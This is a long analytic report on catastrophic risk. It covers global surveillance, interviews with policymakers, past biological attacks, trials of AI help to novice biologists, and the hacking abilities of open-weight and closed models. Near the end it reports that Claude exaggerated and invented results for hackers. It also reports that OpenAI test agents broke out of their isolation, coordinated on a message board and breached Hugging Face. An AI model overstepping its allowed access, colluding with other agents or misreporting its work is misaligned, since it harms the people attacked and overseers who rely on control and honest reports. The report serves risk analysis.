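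The economist Bryan Caplan had already described the political danger in *The Totalitarian Threat*, his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume. He observes that past totalitarian governments weakened when a leader died and when citizens could compare their lives with those in freer countries. Better surveillance, longer lives for rulers, and drugs or genetic selection that made people obedient could remove the weakness caused by a leader's death, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. A dictatorship might then last indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe.

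Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one country remains. He acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. If permanent tyranny and extinction were equally bad, a world government that brought a 25 percent risk of tyranny would be worthwhile only if it removed at least as much risk of extinction, or about 0.03 percent a year over a thousand years.

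Some people who fear engineered pandemics or AI put the yearly risk far above 0.03 percent. On their estimates, Bostrom's remedy could be worth its danger if it worked. But this comparison favours his remedy too much, because it assumes that a world government would eliminate every other risk of extinction and ignores the freedom people would lose under constant surveillance even if no tyrant took over. And if control points and better defences could remove most of the danger, the surveillance would have to be justified by the small risk that remained.

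Bostrom is right that a weapon as easy to make as the one in his thought experiment might leave no good options. But nobody has shown that such a weapon exists, and his remedy, worldwide surveillance, would be very hard to dismantle if it proved unnecessary. For now, monitoring sales of synthetic DNA and advanced chips intrudes on far fewer people, which favours finding more control points like these before considering his remedy.

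The monitoring done by Hughes's regulator would fall between these two kinds. He wants it to watch for dangerous AI throughout the world's computer networks, which would be hard to do without seeing a great deal of private activity. He argues that open, democratic societies are safer because their unions, campaigners and journalists can expose a dangerous project. Their ability to do this is a good reason to protect these groups from the regulator too.

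### What policymakers think

The people who would have to create a joint regime seldom appear in this literature. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 of them between late 2019 and the end of 2020. Some were officials in the British government, the United States Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and campaign groups. All worked on AI or biotechnology, though not always on catastrophic risks, and none was chosen for expertise in nanotechnology.

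The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were managing them, and what obstacles governments faced. They first interviewed people they already knew, then asked for introductions to others. This gave them access to senior officials, but the sample was not representative. They then labelled ideas in the transcripts and combined the labels into four themes.

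The first theme was scepticism among policymakers in both fields, who thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, a senior adviser predicted that the world would prepare properly for a pandemic only after something had happened. In early 2020, a United Nations health security specialist said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

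The second was realism about power. Interviewees described governments that put their own citizens first, agencies that competed for money and lawmakers too busy to think beyond the next problem. One warned, as Wilson does, that businesses might move to escape strict local rules. But several also distrusted ambitious plans. The health specialist, who blamed bureaucratic battles over territory, said, "So no matter what lovely system you want to create, it doesn't work."

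The third theme was interviewees' belief that they could personally achieve something through well-timed conversations and small changes of wording. One had helped a congressional aide change a directive so that significant funding went to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. Interviewees disagreed about the language to use. One thought talk of global catastrophe frightened senior leaders, while another hoped to mention it to a general one day without sounding like a "doomsday prepper".

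Many interviewees were more hopeful about action outside government. They mentioned professional standards, research funders, investors and better rewards for scientists who work on safety. No interviewee raised new government institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, unprompted. Nathan and Hyams suggested further research on whether policymakers avoid proposing reforms of their own institutions.

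Nathan and Hyams conclude that the similar complaints about AI and biotechnology are a reason to treat catastrophic risk as a more unified problem. The interviews suggest that short-term politics and rivalry between countries obstruct both fields. But two fields can face the same obstacles without needing the same regulator, and the interviewees' suspicion of large designs counts against Wilson's treaty. The interviewees seem closer to Marchant and Wallach, who would start with existing organizations. The study has no evidence on nanotechnology, so it can't show whether nanotechnology belongs with the other two.

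## What small groups have done with biology

Officials deciding whether to monitor suppliers, laboratories or individuals can look at who has misused biology so far, though there are few cases. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02 percent of all recorded terrorist attacks. The table compares three biological attacks with an experiment that hurt nobody but alarmed many biosecurity specialists.

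| | People | Money | Training | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | A small circle in a commune of about 2,500 | Limited | A nurse ran the work | Keep voters away from a county election | 751 people ill, no deaths, election lost |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1993 | About a dozen leaders of a cult with some 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 | Millions of dollars | A virologist and a physician among the leaders | Hasten the end of the world | No known human casualties from biology |
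| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One, according to the FBI | Unknown | An Army anthrax researcher, according to the FBI | Not established | 22 people ill, of whom five died |
| Horsepox synthesis, 2016 | Two researchers with a company's backing | About $100,000 for DNA | Professional virologists | Vaccine research | A live virus, nobody harmed |

These are the cases that people remember, and a plot that failed quietly would have left no record, so they can't show how often anyone tries. But the four groups differed enough in money, training and motive that comparing them can test some of the claims about what a small group needs.

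### The Rajneeshees

In 1984 the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian spiritual leader, wanted to take over the government of the Oregon county where they had built a commune. Even after busing in thousands of homeless people from other states, they could hope for only about 5,500 votes against some 14,000 local ones. Rajneesh's secretary therefore proposed making the other voters too ill to vote.

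A licensed nurse who ran the commune's medical company led the project, and most of her staff never learned of it. That September, members contaminated food at ten restaurants with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) counts 751 patients. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, 45 of them went to hospital, and all survived. The Rajneeshees lost the election, and their interest in further attacks soon faded.

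They nearly escaped blame as well. In November investigators attributed the outbreak to careless food handling. When a congressman accused the commune the following February, critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. The authorities found the laboratory only later, during criminal investigations in which several members confessed. Doctors may have mistaken other attacks for natural outbreaks, so the list of known attacks may be incomplete.

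### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had almost everything the argument about small groups requires. It had money, property and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who had come to believe his followers should hasten the apocalypse. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) reconstructed what happened from interviews and correspondence with former leaders.

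Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Bleek concludes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that these efforts apparently harmed no one, including members who exposed themselves by accident. One man fell into a tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

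Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either germ. He adds that even with one, it would almost certainly have failed at a later stage, because its production and delivery methods were also poor.

Much of the trouble came from how the cult was organized. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reproduces one of the study's main observations, that the leaders did the key work themselves to keep it secret and so had few skilled people to draw on. They also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The virologist in charge had little experience with bacteria, and Danzig remarked, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

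The same leaders succeeded with chemistry. Their attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig thinks they did better with chemistry because a trained chemist can follow written instructions, whereas biology depends more on tacit knowledge. The difference is probably one of degree, since *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites researchers who find tacit knowledge in every science, and even in using a bread machine.

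Police pressure on the cult was very light, but it helped. In 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and did not revive them until 1992. The police missed a much better opportunity in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later.

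Danzig and colleagues find the failures only partly reassuring. They argue that failed attempts by a group like Aum, which kept trying for years despite accidents and wasted money, may be a warning of later success. Aum did later succeed, if a different kind of weapon counts. But more time might not have made its biological programme work, because the cult kept repeating some of its mistakes.

### The anthrax letters

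In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed at least four letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports 22 cases, half of them from inhaling spores, and five deaths. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at a U.S. Army laboratory, had made and sent the letters alone. He died in 2008, before any trial.

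The scientific part of the case rested on four mutations in the mailed anthrax. CIDRAP's *NRC*, a news article on the review, reports that investigators tested 947 samples from laboratory collections and found all four mutations in eight. Seven of these came from a single flask in Ivins's care, and the eighth, held by another laboratory, had reportedly come from the same flask.

A committee of independent scientists reviewed this work for 18 months and decided that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation and never on the science alone.

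The committee did not clear Ivins or name anyone else. It agreed that the FBI had identified the strain correctly. Laboratories used that strain for research, so whoever sent the letters probably depended on an institution's work, even if it was not Ivins. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events* counts the letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous germ between 1975 and 2016.

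### The horsepox experiment

The people in the fourth case had no wish to hurt anyone. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, wanted to make horsepox for vaccine research. Horsepox was thought to be extinct in nature and is a close relative of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. According to Berger (2024), they told a World Health Organization advisory committee in 2016 that they had built the virus in six months for $100,000.

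Michigan Public (2018) gives about $100,000 as the cost of the DNA alone, which excludes the laboratory, the salaries and the years Evans had spent learning to work with such viruses. But Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, write that synthetic biology can now probably produce any disease-causing virus. The German virologist Gerd Sutter concluded that what was possible with horsepox was also possible with smallpox.

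In an NPR story, Seth Lederman, whose company paid for the work, said that success had seemed very unlikely, so "maybe we didn't spend as much time as you might think on the implications". He also said that he wouldn't have wanted a synthetic virus if he had known he could get a natural sample. This is close to the unilateralist's curse. One company and two scientists, acting in good faith and within Canadian law, made a decision that affected everyone, using information that turned out to be incomplete.

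American rules on dual-use research would not have applied to the horsepox work because, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, the money was private, the work took place abroad, and horsepox was not on the rules' list of germs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) complained that nobody seemed to care.

### Which predictions held

Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough for small groups to misuse these technologies. The horsepox synthesis is the strongest support for his view, because two people in Canada built a large virus without rare materials or a factory. Aum is the strongest evidence against it, since the group had access to the scientific literature and far more money than the Canadian team spent on DNA, yet failed to make a working biological weapon. The Rajneeshees carried out an attack with little money and modest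 training, but only by choosing a germ that rarely kills.

The writers on tacit knowledge did better. Their theory fits Aum's failure, an anthrax attack by a specialist, and the synthesis of horsepox by people with long experience of related viruses. Aum's failure should not count as a successful prediction, however, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed her argument partly from that case. Horsepox is a fairer test, and it favours a narrow form of the theory, in which the need for practical skill keeps amateurs out but does not stop a capable pair of professionals.

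Pinker's claim that few people want senseless destruction fits the Rajneeshees, who wanted to win an election and needed a county left to govern afterwards. It fits Aum badly, because Aum's aim was the end of the world. Rees expected terrorist groups with definite aims to hold back from releasing a disease, and feared a deranged loner instead. He seems not to have allowed for an organization like Aum, which also had staff, money and a trained virologist.

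Those who see large institutions as the main danger can point to the death toll. The three attacks killed five people in total with biological agents. Unit 731, Japan's state programme in the Second World War, employed more than 10,000 people, and Turner and colleagues report estimates ranging from tens of thousands to 400,000 casualties from its attacks in China. Even so, its leaders never found a way of delivering germs in battle that satisfied them. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attack that killed five people in 2001 also originated in a government laboratory, although no government ordered it.

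These cases do little to settle the argument about global catastrophe. Five deaths are one two-millionth of the ten million in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example. The attackers also used poisons and germs that don't spread easily from person to person, while the main fear about small groups is that they will use germs that do. The last forty years provide good evidence that mass poisoning is hard for amateurs, but weaker evidence about what an expert could do with a contagious disease.

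No case combined Aum's motive with the Canadians' skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that people who want to carry out such an attack rarely have the expertise, and much of the world's safety depends on this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will make up for this lack of expertise, writing that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

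In the earlier example, 8,000 people wanted mass death, but the expected number who also had the skill was 0.18. If AI enabled one person in a hundred to do the work, the expected number would rise to 80. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can do anything like this.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet.

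For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks were each harmless but together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

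The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, so this is not evidence that AI made people worse. The result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a rise of about two and a half times.

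Smaller differences mostly favoured AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, but not to have helped more of them finish the work in the time available.

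Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, to 2.62, so it includes no effect. The estimated probability of some benefit was roughly 85 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

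The same model gives an estimated ratio of about 1.3 for completing all three core tasks, which is no larger than the ratio for a single task, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for every step in a longer project would also be a mistake.

### What the trial can show

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions, and the gap between them, were far too large. The trial is therefore good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into competent virologists over a summer. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

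The trial is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Because so few people finished, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Even a doubling would matter a great deal for public safety.

It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, and some of the tasks were easier than their real counterparts. This makes the success rates look higher than they would be outside the study. On the other hand, participants could work only 20 hours a week, had to stop after eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, limits that a determined person wouldn't face.

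The internet group's results are evidence against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Five beginners in that group completed the core tasks with a search engine and a well-stocked laboratory but no teacher. More than half of the group kept the cells alive, which specialists had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, which suggests that video can convey some of the skill that written instructions leave out.

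Hong and colleagues' trial tested novices, but the people who came closest to causing a catastrophe in the historical cases were not beginners. Aum's virologist knew a good deal of biology but lacked experience with the germs he was trying to use. Someone like him could recognize bad advice from a chatbot more often than a beginner and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason AI appears to help trained researchers more than it helped their novices. Because the trial excluded people like him, it can't show how much AI would have helped Aum.

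### Why the test scores looked so different

Beginners with AI do far better at biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study did not test laboratory work.

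On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, AI models have scored higher alone than novices have with AI. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The comparison is rough because the models were not all the same age. But if a model alone can score about twice as high as a novice with a model, novices are probably failing to ask for or use much of the information it can provide.

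OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. The Hong trial gave novices access to o3, among other models. A developer judging the danger from test scores alone would have expected a much larger effect than the one measured in the laboratory.

Participants' poor manual skills or bad advice from the chatbots could explain the gap. The distinction matters because newer models can give better advice even if novices' manual skills don't improve. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the models often gave wrong answers. The problem was serious in the DNA assembly task, where models recommended the wrong materials. Models from 2026 gave more accurate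 advice.

This makes the trial less reassuring, since one of the obstacles that held the novices back in 2025 has shrunk. It doesn't establish that they would succeed today, because a person can misunderstand correct advice or carry it out badly, and nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), a team at SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the troubleshooting test, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Aum's record gives some reason to doubt that those skills are so basic.

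Machines might also do the manual work. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent. Using such a laboratory takes much less manual skill, but the laboratory is expensive, and its owner can ask who the customers are and refuse dangerous work, as a DNA supplier can. A robotic laboratory that accepted anyone who could pay would be a much greater concern than a better chatbot.

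In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had begun a biological weapons project on its own, obtained materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous germ.

### What the developers decided

In July 2025, while the novices were still at work, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk as a precaution. OpenAI had no firm proof that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm, but it could no longer rule this out. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards that year for similar reasons.

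The trial and the rating concern different questions, so they do not conflict. Hong and colleagues measured what AI did for an average beginner, while a developer has to worry about the most capable and determined of many millions of users. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it does not justify removing a precaution. The "High" rating was a precautionary decision rather than a measurement, although some commentators have treated it as proof of danger.

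Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it concluded that its technology had reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its threshold for help with novel ones. In the earlier formula, the threshold for known weapons mainly concerns how many people could attempt an attack, while the one for novel weapons concerns how terrible the worst attack could be, which is closer to existential risk.

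These are companies' judgements of their own products. A developer might exaggerate a danger to make a model sound impressive, or play it down to avoid the cost of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell which it has done. The finding about known weapons deserves to be taken seriously because it imposes costs on Anthropic. It would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the Boston trial with current models and included people with some training.

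In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports. Its two tasks are to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research. Its reliance on the companies' money is a weakness, because it may have to tell them their products are unsafe.

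RAND, an American research organization, argues that no single safeguard will be enough, and recommends restricting access to the riskiest AI tools, screening orders for materials, detecting misuse and deterring attackers. The older cases also support combining safeguards. Tighter laboratory security might have prevented the anthrax letters, and promptly testing the samples from Aum's neighbourhood might have led the police to the cult before the subway attack. In Oregon, the most useful safeguard would have been an investigator willing to accept that the salad had been poisoned deliberately.

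## What small groups, and AI systems themselves, have done with AI

The most capable AI systems are far harder to build than a horsepox virus but far easier to use. A few companies with enormous computing budgets train them, and then anyone with a credit card can rent one. The danger from small groups therefore depends less on who can build an AI system than on who can use one and what they manage to do with it. An AI system may also take harmful steps that nobody asked for, a danger the biological cases lack.

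### Who can build it

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers improve. The amount of arithmetic required roughly indicates who can afford to train the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates this amount for many models and scores them on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

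| Model | Developer | Released | Weights | Training arithmetic (trillion trillion operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148 |

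Every developer in the table is a company. But the computation needed to match an earlier model falls quickly. Half a year after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated computation. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the scores have margins of several points, so the true ratio could be very different. Later developers can copy published methods and train on the answers of earlier models, which may explain some of the reduction.

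The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million in computing, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo might be able to afford this, but it would also need a large team of skilled engineers, and the cult couldn't properly staff one biology laboratory. Such a group would have little reason to train its own model anyway, since DeepSeek gives V3 away for free.

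### How open-weight models spread a capability

When a company keeps its model's parameters private, customers send their requests to the company's computers. The company can read the requests, refuse some of them, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the parameters gives up these powers, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it on their own machines, using copies that nobody can recall.

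Publishing a model raises the number of people with access, a term in the formula for small-group risk, from those a company is willing to serve to everyone with suitable hardware. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best systems from a year or less before.

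Safeguards built into the published models do little to stop misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks for its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this barely slowed the testers. British and American government institutes later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its safeguards blocked neither the development of attacks nor hacking operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

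Price isn't much of a barrier either. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Open release has benefits. A hospital can run such a model without sending its records to anyone, and researchers can study the model's inner workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the victim of the breach described below, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

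### How much time access limits buy

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. AISI measured the lag in hacking ability. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to some that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a long simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

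A company that restricts its model gains time only until it relaxes the restriction, somebody steals the parameters, or an open-weight model catches up. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would limit access to the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers. Anyone could have a comparable model by January 2027 if open-weight models lag by four months, or by April if they lag by seven.

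Other estimates of the lag are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. That would increase Epoch AI's estimate of four months to nearly eight, which in Astra's case would last until about the end of April 2027.

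The gap may not be narrowing as steadily as AISI's comparison suggests. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

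Saying that open-weight AI models trail closed ones by some number of months may understate what an open-weight model can do for someone willing to pay. Lyptus Research measures models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models trail the best closed models by about 5.7 months. Open-weight models should therefore manage tasks about half as long. But letting one closed model process five times as much text raised its limit from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker could more than close the gap by paying for more processing.

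Developers can repair many known software flaws in half a year, but the repairs protect only people who have received them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### What attackers have done with AI

The clearest case of a small group comes from an August 2025 report by Anthropic. It described a criminal who used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and to threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic believed that one person had done what would previously have taken a team. This is Joy's prediction on a small scale, because AI supplied skilled labour that the criminal would otherwise have had to recruit.

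A larger campaign followed within months. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

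Anthropic said with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. If so, it does not count as a small group here, however few people were involved, because it had government backing. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its account.

The campaign therefore supports the view that states are the main danger more than it supports Joy's. But AI can save labour with or without a state's support. If AI does 85 percent of the work, a job for 20 people becomes a job for three. Anthropic also found that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the hackers still had to check what it told them.

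Anthropic detected the campaign because Claude is a closed model. During its ten-day investigation, it banned the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have been able to detect the campaign, although the victims might still have noticed the break-ins.

### Simulated attacks and the "Critical" rating

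Real cases show only what attackers have chosen to do and failed to hide. To find out what models can do, AISI builds imitation company networks with known weaknesses and lets a model attack them without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. A complete attack on it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's full network attacks, and GPT-5.5 was the second, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. AISI tested the first model able to complete expert-level hacking tasks only in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed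 to follow a long plan.

Nobody defends the imitation networks, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. A model that completes the exercise could probably take over a small, badly protected network without human help, but the exercise doesn't establish that it could take over the network of a bank with a competent security team.

OpenAI rates its own models under a framework it published in 2025. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, and "Critical" if it could, for example, find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that models of Astra's class "may have" critical abilities. Six days later it rated Astra Critical, less than seven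 months after it first treated a model as High.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Like the biological ratings, the Critical rating is a company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's independent tests are consistent with it.

### Why an AI system may be the actor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that treating AI as a tool that people use leaves out the most important difference between AI and other technologies. He made the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 volume.

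Yudkowsky warned against imagining an AI system as a person. People expect malice from an enemy and decency from a friend because all human minds are built alike. An artificial mind could differ from ours far more than any two people's minds differ. It could pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly, and destroy things people value if they were in the way or useful as materials. If he is right, an AI system could cause mass destruction without anyone, including the system, wanting it, so Pinker's point that few people want mass destruction is no reassurance.

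He also thought that AI didn't belong on a list beside medicine or manufacturing, because intelligence produces all the other technologies. A sufficiently capable system might invent dangerous biotechnology or nanotechnology on its own. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) describe a milder version, in which AI speeds up human research and makes a dangerous pathogen easier to engineer. They consider it more speculative that AI would speed up work on molecular manufacturing in the same way.

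Yudkowsky was also concerned about speed. If an AI system can improve its own design, each improvement may lead to more. He took his illustration from nuclear physics. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement starts a series of about 1,700 (1 ÷ 0.0006) and then progress stops. If the average is 1.0006, the series may never end. A tiny difference in the system could therefore determine whether progress is slow or explosive, and its makers might get little warning. Nobody has measured this average for a real system, and it would probably change as the easy improvements ran out.

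Yudkowsky had almost no experimental evidence to draw on when he wrote. Opinion has since moved towards taking the danger seriously. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that most experts who warn of human extinction don't call it likely. They say the probability is unclear and nobody can dismiss it.

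### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a long series of actions, had broken into its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was, and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

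OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately and without the internet, but it had left out many of the safeguards it uses in the models it offers customers, to see what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from a model OpenAI used only internally.

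OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were at most about 3.5 percent of all the agents launched, but more than half of those that had found the message board.

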